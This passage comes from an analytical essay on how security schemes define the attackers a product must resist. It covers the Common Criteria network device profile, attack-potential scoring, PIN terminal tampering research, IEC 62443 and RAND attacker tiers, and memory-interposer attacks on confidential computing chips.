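The limited functionality assumption changed more substantially. In 2014 it described the product, which "should not provide" a platform for unrelated applications. In 2025 it describes the conduct of administrators, so a device may have an interface that could run other software as long as nobody uses it for that. CCMB allows assumptions only about a product's surroundings, and the new wording fits that rule better. It also shifts some of the burden from the maker to the customer. The matching objective does not fully reflect this change, because it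 still requires that the device have no general-purpose computing capabilities beyond what it needs to operate. ND iTC gives no reason for the rewording, and its revision history describes version 4.0 only as "Released for use".

In the 2014 draft, one threat was an accident, in which a component "may fail" and leave the device open to attack. Version 4.0 adds an attacker to this threat, an outsider who uses the failed or compromised function. Password cracking is no longer a separate threat, but the community moved weak passwords into the threat of stolen credentials, so an attacker who cracks a password is still covered.

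### Exact conformance

If a vendor builds a firewall that erases its keys when someone opens the case, a laboratory cannot test that feature as part of an evaluation under this profile. The ND iTC requires exact conformance, which means that the vendor's security target must contain every mandatory requirement and none from outside the profile.

The vendor still has some choices, such as which protocol protects remote logins, and each selection brings further requirements. It may also include optional requirements from an annex. It cannot choose its threats and assumptions, however, and copies those that apply to its type of product. Microsoft could add nine threats to those in NSA's profile and ask for a higher assurance level, but a firewall vendor who claims this profile can do neither.

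The rule protects buyers from a vendor who drops an awkward threat or adds impressive-sounding ones that are easy to meet. It also means that any two certified routers have been evaluated against the same list of threats. But a buyer who faces stronger attackers cannot get a broader claim evaluated under the profile, even if a vendor is willing to make one and pay for the tests.

A wider claim has to come from the community or from the author of an approved add-on. ND iTC's *Allowed-with list* names the modules and packages that a vendor may combine with the profile, and states that listing is not an endorsement. A firewall module, which the community updated in March 2026, adds requirements for filtering traffic. Many products are evaluated without such additions. In slides on its work in fiscal year 2023, NIAP counted 77 evaluations, of which 36 (47 per cent) were of network devices, and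 half of those used the basic profile alone.

A vendor could write its own security target without the profile, but it would give up a commercial advantage. NIAP (2023) promised to include products on its approved list if they conform exactly to version 3.0e and follow its other policies. A broader evaluation that did not earn this listing would be hard to justify commercially.

### The attackers who came

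State-backed groups have since attacked these products. In June 2024 the Dutch National Cyber Security Centre reported that a Chinese campaign had compromised at least 20,000 FortiGate firewalls, made by the American company Fortinet, through a flaw in their VPN software. The attackers reached about 14,000 of them in the roughly two months before Fortinet disclosed the flaw. Dutch intelligence services had already found that the campaign's malware could survive a firmware upgrade.

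A second case concerns Cisco's Adaptive Security Appliances, which combine a firewall with a VPN gateway. In September 2025 the US cybersecurity agency CISA issued *Emergency Directive 25-03*, which ordered federal agencies to check their appliances for intruders. Attackers had used previously unknown flaws to run their own code without logging in, and had altered the read-only memory to keep control through restarts and upgrades. CISA linked this to a campaign that Cisco had attributed to a state-backed group in 2024. According to Cisco, the attackers also switched off logging and crashed devices to hinder investigators.

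The profile covers these attackers because they were outsiders who came in over the network, but it does much less to address how they got in. Its functional requirements cover logs, cryptography, logins, management, self-tests, updates and secure connections, and a device can meet them all and still have a programming error in its VPN login page. The profile deals with such errors by having the laboratory search for known weaknesses and by assuming that the customer installs updates. Neither helps against a flaw that only the attacker knows about. A Fortinet customer who installed every update on the day of release would have met the assumption and still been exposed for two months.

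The requirements on logging and self-tests partly address an attacker who has compromised the device. ND iTC expects an attacker to find a "flaw in the product" and act without the administrator's knowledge, and it requires the device to be able to send its logs to a separate server. If the device does so, an intruder who switches off logging leaves a gap that someone could notice. Self-tests help only if the attacker has not also changed the code that runs them.

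A buyer would therefore learn little from finding out whether a hacked model had a certificate. A certificate under the profile would have been evidence that the device checked its updates, encrypted its management traffic and withstood an attacker with basic skills, all of which could be true of a firewall that an intelligence service controlled. The intrusions are better evidence about the profile's scope, because they show that well-resourced attackers choose these devices and that the excluded part of the problem is large.

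### A shared minimum

The published record gives little support for blaming the narrow scope even partly on vendors, although they have an obvious interest in requirements that their products already meet. Governments asked for minimum requirements before the community existed, the main assumptions were already in its first public draft, and other governments have endorsed the result. Vendors' arguments in meetings are harder to trace, and a vendor would not need to remove a threat that nobody had proposed.

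The benefits are easier to demonstrate. Anyone can download the list of threats and assumptions, compare it with earlier versions, and see which duties fall to the customer. A buyer of Windows 2000 had to find a second document to learn which attackers NSA had left out. The buyer of a certified router still has to infer how strong an attacker the evaluators assumed, but the listed assumptions are the same for competing products, so the buyer needs to read them only once.

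A shared minimum helps most when buyers treat it as a minimum. CESG did so in 2015, when it wrote that an evaluation might give some useful information about how securely a product can be managed, or contribute to a broader assessment. An office that makes no further checks once a product is certified gets less protection from the certificate. Exact conformance makes this mistake more serious, because no certificate under the profile can show that a product withstands attackers beyond those that the profile and its approved add-ons cover.

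The ND iTC could reduce the problem without adding tests if it stated the level of attacker beside the eight threats and said that the profile does little to stop an attacker who knows of an undisclosed flaw. A critic who wants that change can write to the community and ask to join. The wait may be long, since almost two years passed between versions 3.0e and 4.0, and the community still lists both as current.

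## Payment terminals: rating how capable an attacker a product must resist

A firewall certified under the network device profile has withstood an attacker with basic attack potential, a rating based on a points total. An annex to Common Criteria's *Common Methodology for Information Technology Security Evaluation* (2022), the manual for test laboratories, has a table that evaluators use to convert the effort behind an attack into points. The total determines whether a product must withstand that attack.

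### Adding up the points

Evaluators score five factors. The first is the time an attacker needs to find a weakness, work out an attack and carry it out. The second is the attacker's general expertise, and the third is how much the attacker must know about the specific product. The fourth is the window of opportunity, which is the access the attack needs, measured in days or in the number of samples it uses up. The fifth is equipment, which ranges from things anyone can download to custom-built tools.

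Suppose a hotel chain buys room safes with an electronic lock. An expert gets hold of the service manual, which the maker shares only under non-disclosure agreements, and practises for three weeks on her own safe with specialised equipment. She can then open any safe of that model during a one-night stay. Later she publishes instructions and a program that let any guest with a laptop do the same in minutes.

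| Factor | Points available | Expert's attack | Points | Guest's attack | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 0 (a day or less) to 19 (over six months) | Three weeks | 4 | Minutes | 0 |
| Expertise | 0 (layman) to 8 (experts in several fields) | Expert | 6 | Layman | 0 |
| Knowledge of the product | 0 (public) to 11 (critical secrets) | Restricted | 3 | Public | 0 |
| Window of opportunity | 0 (unlimited access) to 10 (difficult) | Easy | 1 | Easy | 1 |
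| Equipment | 0 (standard) to 9 (several kinds of bespoke tool) | Specialised | 4 | Standard | 0 |
| Total | | | 18 | | 1 |

A total of 0 to 9 points counts as basic, 10 to 13 as enhanced-basic, 14 to 19 as moderate, 20 to 24 as high and 25 or more as beyond high. The expert's attack therefore requires moderate attack potential, and the guest's requires only basic.

Whether the safe passes depends on which of the five levels of vulnerability analysis, AVA_VAN.1 to AVA_VAN.5, the maker has claimed. At the first two levels the safe must withstand every attack that scores below 10. The limit rises to 14 at AVA_VAN.3, 20 at AVA_VAN.4 and 25 at AVA_VAN.5. Because the expert's attack scores 18, the safe fails at AVA_VAN.4 but can still pass at AVA_VAN.3. If it passes, the evaluators record the flaw as a residual vulnerability, a known weakness that only attackers above the claimed level can exploit.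 Once the instructions are public, the same safe fails at every level.

The level also determines how thoroughly the evaluators search for vulnerabilities. At AVA_VAN.1 and AVA_VAN.2, they need to know only what appears on security mailing lists and in regular bulletins. From AVA_VAN.3, they also search conference papers and university theses, and at the top two levels they work through all the design evidence following a plan. A low level therefore excludes strong attackers in two ways, because the product doesn't have to resist their attacks and the evaluators don't have to search for them thoroughly.

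Small judgements can change the result. If the evaluators think the expert would need five weeks instead of three, time scores 7 points, the total is 21, and the safe passes at AVA_VAN.4. The Common Criteria board concedes that the values are "not mathematically proven" and warns that weaknesses which look hard to exploit one by one may be easier to exploit in combination. In the board's own worked example, a layman guesses a four-digit pass number in about 42 hours, which scores one point. The board describes this as below basic, although basic starts at zero in its table.

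The points leave out motivation, which the board lists as part of attack potential but finds hard to turn into a probability. The product's surroundings can also override the points. If the evaluators assume that guards patrol often enough to catch anyone who needs two weeks with the product, they may treat the attack as impossible, even for an expert whom the points would have included.

Before the evaluation begins, whoever writes a protection profile or security target can use the table to score each attack the product must resist, then claim a level that covers the highest score.

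### Two terminals on British shop counters

Payment terminals are hard to rate this way because strangers handle them all day. In 2008, a British customer put a bank card into a PIN entry device and typed a PIN, which the device passed to the card for checking. In *Thinking inside the box*, Drimer, Murdoch and Anderson (2008) examined two of the most widely used models, the Ingenico i3300 and Verifone's Dione Xtreme. They bought their devices online for under $20 each.

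Both models had passed an evaluation for Visa, which expressed the attacker's effort in money and time. A terminal had to meet one of four conditions: defeating its tamper detection cost more than $25,000 per terminal, or planting a PIN-stealing bug cost more than $25,000, took more than ten hours, or led to detection. The Ingenico had also passed an evaluation for APACS, the British banks' trade association. APACS's protection profile required the terminal to detect any added PIN-tapping device with high probability, or to respond automatically in a way that kept the data safe.

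Drimer and colleagues found that neither terminal met any of Visa's conditions and that the Ingenico also failed APACS's requirement. They bypassed the protection with a short wire and either a bent paperclip or a needle, depending on the model. Attaching the tap took minutes with some practice. According to *PIN Entry Device (PED) vulnerabilities*, a page of questions and answers by Drimer, Murdoch and Anderson, the recording equipment cost a couple of hundred pounds and using it took some experience of digital design. For the BBC programme Newsnight, they repeated the attack in a London shop with the owner's consent, and read a journalist's card details and PIN without setting off the tamper detection. A criminal could have used these details to make a magnetic-stripe copy of the card and withdraw cash abroad.

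The 2022 table gives a rough idea of how weak this protection was. Someone repeating the attack would need less than a day (0 points), proficient skill (3), public information (0), easy access (1) and either standard or specialised equipment (0 or 4). The total is 4 or 8 points, which counts as basic, but this total leaves out the time the researchers spent finding the weakness.

The makers had fitted switches, sensors and hard-setting resin, which protected the banks' secret keys fairly well. But card details and PINs travelled unencrypted between the card and the terminal. The banks could have issued cards that encrypt the PIN, but they chose a cheaper type and saved perhaps $1 a card on 70 million accounts. The terminal therefore had to protect the connection, but nobody had clearly explained this to its designers. The relevant specifications and test documents ran to more than 3,600 pages,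 and an industry insider told the researchers that designers got no guidance on how their module fitted into the whole.

APACS had included this attacker in its profile, so Drimer and his co-authors mainly disputed the evidence that the terminals met the requirement. They also made the unusual objection that the profile's scope was too broad. They doubted that anyone could build a cheap, compact terminal that protects the connection to the card, and thought the profile should never have assumed this was possible. A laboratory that took the requirement literally might have had to fail every terminal on the market.

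Other attackers do seem to have been missing. The specifications the researchers read considered only criminals who listen to the connection, not those who alter its messages. The banks also seemed to assume that merchants were honest, as Drimer and colleagues complained, although shop staff spend all day with the terminal and fraudsters had already posed as service engineers. Cardholders had no say in this. Merchants bought terminals from a list the banks had approved, and customers who reported fraud were often accused of carelessness or complicity.

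### "Evaluated" or "certified"

In November 2007, three months before publication, the researchers sent a draft to Visa, APACS, both manufacturers and GCHQ, the intelligence agency that oversaw Common Criteria certification in Britain. They requested the evaluation reports and asked whether the terminals would lose their approval and the laboratories their licences.

GCHQ explained that the Ingenico had been "evaluated" under the Common Criteria but not "certified". For certification, a government body checks that the security target is appropriate and that the laboratory tests the product properly. The agreement under which countries recognise each other's certificates also requires the reports on certified products to be public. The Ingenico had neither the government checks nor a public report. APACS had approved it based on a secret laboratory report, and refused to name the laboratory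 or the country that had licensed it.

GCHQ would object to a false claim that a product was certified, but not to the label "Common Criteria Evaluated" on a product without a certificate. Few shopkeepers could have known the difference, and the official website made it harder to see by heading its list of certified products "List of evaluated products". One of the researchers had seen expert witnesses for the banks rely in court on a terminal being "certified".

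APACS defended the secrecy of the evaluation reports, writing that it knew of no "widely recognised and credible evaluation methodology process" that makes such reports public. This seems to conflict with GCHQ's account of the rules for certified products. APACS also said the earlier evaluations had found no weakness that needed further measures. It refused to withdraw the terminals, saying that tampering was harder than the researchers claimed and that criminals had simpler methods. Verifone referred the questions to APACS, Visa and GCHQ. Ingenico did not answer them, and Visa never acknowledged the draft, although somebody there downloaded it.

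The point about simpler methods has some merit, since crooked fuel station staff apparently copied card data from the local network and watched customers type their PINs. But Visa's and APACS's requirements applied whether or not tampering was the easiest crime, and a customer in a dispute with her bank needed to know whether the terminal could leak her PIN. APACS also said the number of compromised terminals in Britain was minimal. The researchers replied that defendants in two criminal cases then under way were accused of stealing eight-figure sums.

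Drimer, Murdoch and Anderson (2009), in *Failures of Tamper-Proofing in PIN Entry Devices*, again blamed both the design of the terminals and the process that certified them. They explained the certification failure by economic incentives. The vendor chooses and pays the laboratory, so laboratories have a reason to be lenient, and the authorities appear never to have withdrawn a licence. This explanation is plausible, but two terminals out of more than 200 types on sale in Europe cannot establish how common the problem was. GCHQ had argued that its supervision counters any competition among laboratories to lower their standards. The Ingenico case is weak evidence against this because GCHQ had not supervised that evaluation, but it does show that a vendor could use the Common Criteria name without the supervision.

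The researchers proposed two reforms. Payment systems would have a short public document stating the threats they must cope with and, for each protected part, what attackers are assumed to be able to do, which outside critics could use to contest the scope. Certification bodies would also pay anyone who found a flaw in a product the public has to rely on, $10,000 for each flaw at EAL3 and $100,000 at EAL4. These rewards would mostly test the evidence, and a certification body would lose money if a laboratory it regulates was careless.

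### Tiers for factories and AI companies

Visa defined the attacker by a limit of $25,000 or ten hours, while the Common Criteria use a points total. Other schemes sort attackers into a few tiers described in words.

IEC 62443 is a family of standards for industrial control systems, the computers that run factories and power plants. It ties each of its four security levels to a set of countermeasures. According to ISAGCA, an industry alliance that promotes the standards, IEC 62443 also distinguishes the level a product can provide from the level the owner aims for and the level the plant achieves. A plant that leaves a product's protections switched off may achieve a lower level than the product can provide.

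The American research organisation RAND defined five operational capacity categories in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a study of how to prevent theft of a trained AI model's learned parameters. Each category describes an operation rather than a type of person, and its figures are rough upper limits. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) uses the same categories unchanged to study the theft of AI developers' techniques.

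| Tier | Skill | People, time and money | Motivation | State backing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IEC 62443 SL1 | None, because the violation is casual or coincidental | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| SL2 | Generic | Low resources, simple means | Low | Not stated |
| SL3 | Specific to industrial control systems | Moderate resources, sophisticated means | Moderate | Not stated |
| SL4 | Specific to industrial control systems | Extended resources, sophisticated means | High | Not stated |
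| RAND OC1 | Some limited professional expertise | One person, several days, $1,000 | Not stated | None |
| OC2 | Broadly capable in information security | One person, several weeks, $10,000 | Not stated | None |
| OC3 | Experienced professionals, or an insider with less skill | Ten people, several months, $1 million | Not stated | None |
| OC4 | Experience in several professions, including spying | 100 people, a year, $10 million | Not stated | Yes, such as legal cover and intercepted communications |
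| OC5 | Years ahead of the public state of the art | 1,000 people, years, $1 billion | Not stated | Yes, with access built up over decades |

The IEC levels use adjectives to grade an attacker's skill, resources and motivation, and Microchip's *The ISA/IEC 62443 Approach to Security* describes the definitions as qualitative. ISCI's *62443 SL2 as a Minimum Baseline* (2024) recommends SL2 as the minimum because SL1, the lowest level, does not address intentional attacks. A buyer who sees "security level 1" on a controller could easily think it protects against at least unskilled intruders.

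RAND's categories are defined by numbers for people, time and money, and also by state backing, which an attacker cannot simply buy. A criminal group with $10 million still has no legal cover and cannot tap a national telephone network. At the top of the scale, the categories are therefore finer than the IEC levels. A developer who claims protection against OC4 excludes only the top-priority operations of the most capable states.

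### Where tiers help and where they mislead

Tiers let different products or companies describe the attackers they claim to resist in the same terms, and AI developers have begun to use them in their own policies. RAND's definitions are also specific enough for a critic to object that a particular rival state would spend more than $10 million, while a claim that a group's resources are "moderate" is much harder to dispute. The Common Criteria points allow more detailed criticism, because a critic can challenge each of the five scores separately, but only if the laboratory publishes them.

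The names people attach to tiers can undo some of this precision. The IEC definitions, as ISAGCA gives them, mention no particular kind of attacker. Schneider Electric's *IEC 62443 Standard*, a product documentation page, adds "Cybercrime, Hacker" to SL2, "Hacktivist, Terrorist" to SL3 and "Nation State" to SL4. It describes the SL2 attacker as an isolated individual with few resources, whereas RAND puts cybercrime syndicates in OC3, with ten professionals and up to $1 million. A factory owner who buys SL2 equipment to keep out cybercriminals may wrongly expect it to resist such syndicates. RAND tries to prevent this kind of confusion by stating that a category's title is only an intuitive example and that the definition beneath it takes precedence.

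RAND puts insiders in OC3 with criminal syndicates, whereas van Oorschot would not tie insiders to any one level. RAND thinks that robust defences against each group cost about the same, although the measures only partly overlap. Grouping them is reasonable for a security budget, but it makes "secure against OC3" hard to interpret, because a company might keep out ten professional hackers and still lose its model to a disgruntled researcher.

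In the 2026 study, experts judged that even OC1 attackers could feasibly exploit exposed passwords, incorrect settings and former employees. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues explain that these attacks succeed mainly because of the defender's mistakes. A tier describes how much effort an attacker can make, but the effort an attack requires also depends on the defender.

Tiers also go out of date, most abruptly when somebody publishes an attack. The hotel safe dropped from 18 points to 1 because nobody had to repeat the expert's three weeks of work. The Common Criteria board notes that people may create attack tools that need little expertise and distribute them freely. When evaluators assess a product built from parts with earlier evaluations, they must look again at an old weakness if exploiting it has become much easier. A certificate isn't updated automatically, so a buyer needs to know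 its date as well as its level.

Reusing an attack spreads its cost, as publication does. RAND points out that a state reuses its attack tools, so each additional target costs it far less than developing them did. If a browser flaw costs $500,000 to find and the attacker uses it against 50 targets, the cost per target is $10,000, which is an OC2 budget. Visa's threshold of $25,000 per terminal has the same weakness if a laboratory includes the cost of working out the attack, because a gang pays that once and can then tamper with hundreds of terminals.

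The attackers in a given tier may also become stronger. According to ISASecure, ISCI's certification scheme for industrial products, attackers' "means, resources, skills and motivation" have all increased significantly. Those four things define the IEC levels. In an essay on improving AI security for IFP, an American think tank, members of the RAND team predict that AI models will increasingly empower attackers with fewer resources. If so, one person with $1,000 will be able to do things that RAND's experts considered infeasible for OC1 in 2024. RAND warned at the time that its feasibility scores were current estimates and might change substantially.

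Even an accurate tier describes a single operation, and a defender may face many. RAND's feasibility scores concern the chance that one attempt succeeds, and RAND notes that the combined chance is higher if many attempts are likely. It estimates that the leading states can each carry out more than 100 OC4 operations a year. If a company's defences stop 98 per cent of such operations, which would seem to justify a claim to be secure against OC4, the chance that at least one of 100 independent attempts succeeds is still 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87 per cent.

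## Confidential computing chips: physical attackers excluded, customers unaware

The makers of server processors trust cloud companies, which keep the servers in their own buildings, much as British banks trusted merchants with payment terminals. This trust is more awkward, because the processors are supposed to protect customers from the cloud companies.

### What a trusted execution environment promises

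A business that rents a cloud server usually gets a virtual machine, which is a simulated computer. A program called the hypervisor runs many of these on one physical server, and whoever controls it can normally read everything in their memory. A trusted execution environment (TEE) is an area protected by the processor that is meant to prevent this. The processor encrypts data before sending it to the memory modules and decrypts it only when it returns, so the hypervisor can read only scrambled bytes. Intel's Software Guard Extensions (SGX) protect an application or part of one, while Intel's Trust Domain Extensions (TDX) and AMD's SEV-SNP protect a whole virtual machine. Vendors sell this as confidential computing.

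In *Supporting Intel® SGX on Multi-Package Platforms*, which first appeared in March 2021, Intel engineers Johnson, Makaram and colleagues (2025) explain that cloud companies want the technology because most of them would like to tell customers "you don't have to trust us" to keep data secret. AMD (2020) similarly writes that cloud customers may want to protect their virtual machines from the cloud administrator. Georgia Tech's *TEE.fail* lists uses of TEEs, including confidential cryptocurrency transactions, the training of proprietary AI models and encrypted chats.

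### Three attacks for under $1,000

In the autumn of 2025, two university teams published three attacks on these products. Each uses an interposer, a small device that sits between the processor and a memory module.

| | Battering RAM | WireTap | TEE.fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published | 30 September 2025 | 30 September 2025 | 28 October 2025 |
| Equipment | Under €50 | Under $1,000 | Under $1,000 |
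| Access | Brief access to the motherboard | Access to the server, under 45 minutes | Access to the server, about 15 minutes |
| Memory type | DDR4 | DDR4 | DDR5, which is newer |
| Products | Intel SGX, AMD SEV-SNP | Intel SGX | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP, and indirectly Nvidia's confidential computing |
| Result | Read and changed protected SGX data, and made a tampered AMD virtual machine pass as genuine | Extracted a key that Intel servers use to prove they are genuine | Extracted such keys from fully updated Intel servers, and signing keys from an AMD virtual machine |

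The attacks exploit a shortcut in how server processors encrypt memory. The same data stored at the same address always produces the same encrypted text, so someone who can watch the memory traffic can learn to recognise it. The processor also does not fully check that the data it reads back is the data it last wrote.

*TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) summarises the third attack. Earlier work had put the cost of this kind of equipment at about $170,000, but the researchers built theirs from second-hand parts with tweezers and simple soldering irons. The attacker also needs control of the server's operating system, which a cloud company already has. With the stolen Intel key, the researchers could present another computer's Nvidia proof as their own and run the work with no protection, without breaking Nvidia's graphics processors.

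The Battering RAM team thinks real attackers might include rogue cloud employees, data centre technicians and the police, according to SecurityWeek's *Battering RAM Attack Breaks Intel and AMD Security Tech With $50 Device*. Somebody could also tamper with the memory modules in the factory or during shipping. KU Leuven, the Belgian university where several of the team work, says the attack leaves no trace. None of the researchers reports finding an attack device in a working data centre.

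### "Out of scope", and where the vendors had written it

Intel said the first two attacks were "outside the scope of the boundary of protection" that its memory encryption offers, and that it would not issue a CVE, an entry in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities. In *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* (2025), a security bulletin on Battering RAM, AMD said it planned no mitigations because the exploit was "outside the scope of the published threat model for SEV-SNP". Both companies kept their positions after the TEE.fail attack, Intel in *TEE.fail* (2025) and AMD in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025).

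Both companies had published the exclusion years earlier. AMD's is on page 6 of its January 2020 white paper, under the heading "Physical Access Attacks". AMD claims protection against cold boot attacks, in which someone analyses memory chips offline, but excludes "on-line DRAM integrity attacks", such as attacking the memory connection while the virtual machine is running. Its reason was that these attacks are very complex and need a lot of local access and resources. A €50 device is good evidence against the claim about resources. The 2025 bulletins repeat the exclusion without giving the reason.

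The wording fits some of the three attacks better than others. Battering RAM interferes with memory while the machine runs, which AMD had clearly excluded. TEE.fail only eavesdrops on the memory connection. AMD's bulletin on TEE.fail cites the threat table in the white paper, but the table's two rows on physical access cover offline analysis and active corruption, not eavesdropping on a running machine. A careful customer could have read "attacking" the memory connection as including eavesdropping, or could have concluded that the encryption was meant to protect against it.

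Intel's exclusion was harder to find. It is in a table near the end of Johnson and colleagues' section on memory, which compares two forms of SGX. For physical attacks on the server version, the table has "No" under integrity and under protection against replayed data, and "Yes" with an asterisk under confidentiality. According to the note, the encryption helps only if the attacker sees the encrypted text once, and not while the system is changing the data. The "No" entries therefore exclude Battering RAM, but only the note excludes WireTap and TEE.fail.

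The older desktop version of SGX did have these protections. *An Off-Chip Attack on Hardware Enclaves via the Memory Bus* (2019) notes that SGX's threat model included physical attacks such as cold boot. When Intel moved SGX to large servers, it narrowed the threat model but kept the name. It also kept the same programming interface, so that software written for a desktop chip would "just work" on a server. A developer who moved a program to a server would have had no technical reason to look up which attackers Intel had excluded.

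### What providers told their customers

Some providers largely left out the exclusion when they described the technology. Morphisms, a service provider, states in its documentation that AMD's technology protects "against physical system access", but AMD claimed this only for offline attacks. AMD's own publicity also suggested broader protection. Singh, presenting SEV-SNP for the company in 2021, described it as useful wherever "the hosting environment cannot be trusted", although the next slide limited the physical protection to offline attacks.

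Independent experts used similar language. The security writer Bruce Schneier had explained in an earlier essay, which he quotes in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (Schneier, 2025), that a TEE can keep the cloud provider from seeing what the TEE computes. The quoted passage mentions no exception for a provider that opens the computer's case. A TU Graz abstract for a talk by one of the Battering RAM researchers includes eavesdropping on the memory connection among the threats that confidential computing promises to stop. The abstract is weaker evidence, because the speaker was about to show that promise failing.

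Cryptocurrency networks relied most heavily on the broad reading. Many let anyone join with their own server, located anywhere, if it can prove it has a genuine TEE. Chuang and colleagues tested several of these networks. They showed that a dishonest operator of BuilderNet, a part of the Ethereum system that uses TDX to assemble transactions worth millions of dollars a month, could extract its secrets and trade ahead of its users without detection. By attacking a single node, they also got the master key of Secret, a network for private contracts with a market value of $57 million. All of Secret's validators, the computers that run the network, share that key.

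According to Chuang and colleagues, these networks often acknowledged that TEEs had a poor security record, so "unaware" does not quite describe them, but they argued that physical attacks needed a laboratory and expensive equipment. AMD had made much the same argument in 2020. The networks' mistake was to treat a cost estimate as permanent in a setting where the attacker could own the server. It is much less clear what ordinary business customers of the large cloud companies believed. A provider's loose wording could easily have misled a customer, but it is not evidence of how many were misled.

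### A proof that omits who holds the machine

Customers can check a TEE from a distance through remote attestation. On an Intel server, it works roughly as follows:

1. Intel builds a unique secret into each processor and issues a certificate for a key derived from it.
2. When protected software starts, the processor records a fingerprint of the code.
3. The server signs the fingerprint, together with details of the processor and its firmware, using a key that the certificate vouches for.
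4. The customer's computer checks the signature against Intel's certificates, compares the fingerprint with the expected one, and only then sends its data.

The signed statement can therefore show that the processor is genuine, that it is running the right code, and that its firmware is current, but not who owns the building that houses it. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a 2026 post by an engineer at the blockchain company Ritual, gives an example. Google publishes the firmware that its protected virtual machines use, so the engineer could run it on an Intel machine in a basement and produce a proof that looks exactly like one from a Google data centre.

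Suppose a hospital sends patient records to a company that analyses them on a rented TEE. The chipmaker's white paper excludes physical attacks. The cloud company knows this and guards its building. The analysis company writes on its website that not even the cloud provider can see the records. The hospital's software checks the signed proof, finds a genuine processor with current firmware, and sends the records. Everything in the proof may be true, but it does not mention that physical attacks are excluded. Remote attestation has no equivalent of NSA's rule that a vendor's manuals must list such assumptions, and its users are often further removed from the vendor than an administrator who has the manual.

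A stolen key makes the omission worse. *Security Highlight* (2025), from the test-equipment maker Keysight, points out that someone checking a proof cannot know whether a compromised key signed it. Each Intel key belongs to one processor, so a theft exposes only that processor's identity. But a service that accepts any genuine Intel processor will also accept proofs signed with the stolen key, from anywhere in the world. The WireTap team told The Hacker News (2025) that a hacker could use an extracted key to "masquerade as genuine SGX hardware" while running code without SGX's protection. A break-in at one site can therefore harm a network whose users don't know the site exists.

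Intel's system rates a machine "UpToDate", its highest level of trust, when the operator has installed Intel's fixes. Customers can easily mistake this label for an assessment of the whole machine. Intel offers no fix for attacks it considers out of scope, so an up-to-date machine can still be vulnerable to them. Chuang and colleagues took their keys from machines with this rating.

### Guards on the door

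Chipmakers and their supporters have two arguments for excluding physical attackers. The first is that someone else can deal with the physical threat. According to the Ritual engineer's post, Google's data centres have armed guards, biometric checks and six layers of physical access control. Fitting an interposer there would take several people and probably leave witnesses. A dishonest administrator who attacks through software can work alone and remotely, so protection against software attacks removes a large and realistic part of the danger.

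The same company usually runs the hypervisor and owns the building. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), an introduction to AMD's technology, describes a customer who distrusts the company in the first role but trusts it in the second. The product is meant to resist a technician who handles a server that is switched off, but not the same technician opening a running one. The introduction argues that the recent attacks "confirm rather than refute" the decision to exclude physical attacks. This is correct as far as honest labelling goes, since a vendor should not claim to stop an attack it cannot stop, but it does not tell a customer whether the remaining protection is worth paying for.

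The other argument is technical. The desktop version of SGX detected altered or replayed data with an integrity tree, a hierarchy of checks over the protected memory. According to Johnson and colleagues, each extra level of the tree multiplies the memory it can cover by eight. Chuang and colleagues report that protected memory grew from 512 MB in desktop SGX to 1 TB in server SGX, a factor of 2,048, which would take four more levels. The processor may have to fetch each level from memory, which slows programs that use a lot of memory, and the tree itself takes up memory. Intel dropped the tree from server SGX, a decision Johnson and colleagues describe as a trade-off between performance and security.

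Intel has since restored part of the protection it gave up in this trade-off. Its newer Xeon processors have an optional integrity mode, which Intel says gives additional protection against attacks like Battering RAM. But Intel also lists those processors among the ones that TEE.fail concerns, so the option does not fully solve the problem. Chuang and colleagues agree that strong encryption for such large memories needs further research.

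### The operator as the attacker

Critics accept most of these facts but object to excluding physical attackers. Schneier agrees that the attacks need physical access but says "that's exactly the threat model secure enclaves are supposed to secure against". Unmitigated Risk's *What Is Confidential Computing, What It Isn’t* makes the same point, noting that cloud providers have physical access to every server they operate.

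The critics are right about the cloud company as a whole, because an executive, or a government with power over the company, can order an employee to open a server as easily as to change the hypervisor. The product still protects customers against a rogue administrator who never enters the building and against a hacker who takes over the cloud company's software. The claim "You don't have to trust us" was too broad because the cloud company owns the server and can open it, though "You don't have to trust your administrator's software" would have been defensible.

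Guards also can't stop some of the other attacks that AMD excludes. AMD says in its white paper that the hardware does not specifically prevent certain side-channel attacks, in which an attacker works out secrets from traces such as the timing of memory use, and tells programmers to write sensitive code with these attacks in mind. Unmitigated Risk describes a 2026 attack on Intel's TDX that reconstructed users' prompts to a language model, word for word, from the pattern of its memory accesses. A customer who relied on the building for physical security and on the chip for everything else would still have overlooked this attack.

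Intel explicitly transfers the physical threat to customers, saying that relying parties "should understand the physical protection properties" of the machines they trust. Most customers cannot meet this obligation alone. The payroll customer in the Common Criteria example can lock its own server room, and a nuclear operator can leave enemy attack to the state and its army. A cloud customer has to rely on the cloud provider to protect the server from the provider itself. The customer can read the provider's audit reports and the contract, but then it is trusting the provider in the ordinary way.

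Critics also had no obvious place to dispute the exclusion of physical attackers. Intel and AMD decided for themselves which attacks were in scope. The researchers reported their findings through the usual vulnerability channel, where out-of-scope attacks need no fix, and both companies thanked them. Because the threat model was public, critics could at least show how it differed from what customers had been promised.

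### Proving where a server stands

Neither vendor appears to have widened its scope in 2026. An AMD developer page that lists a March 2026 manual still gives the January 2020 white paper as the account of SEV-SNP. Chuang and colleagues report that Intel believes a microcode update, which changes how a processor behaves after sale, cannot fix the memory encryption in current chips. The researchers expect the attacks to remain possible for the foreseeable future.

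Most of the new work tries to add the missing information to the proof. Intel has published the Platform Ownership Endorsement specification, which lets an operator sign a statement that it controls a particular machine. According to the Ritual engineer's post, it is optional, its tools had not shipped, and AMD had announced no equivalent. Microsoft's cloud already adds its own signature to its proofs. Proof of Cloud, a joint effort by several blockchain projects, sends witnesses to confirm which provider holds a server, but checking processors one at a time does not scale. *TEE Anchor* (2026) proposes a way for organisations to endorse machines that works across different makers' TEEs.

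These schemes would tell users whom they are trusting, but they would not stop that party from opening the server, and a false or careless endorsement would be hard to detect from outside. Customers who can see the operator's name can decide whether to accept the exclusion of physical attackers, which the present proofs do not let them do. According to the engineer, every cryptocurrency network that published a response to the attacks either already had controls on who could join or added them. Secret now admits servers in Microsoft's cloud automatically and requires a vote or an approved list for the rest.

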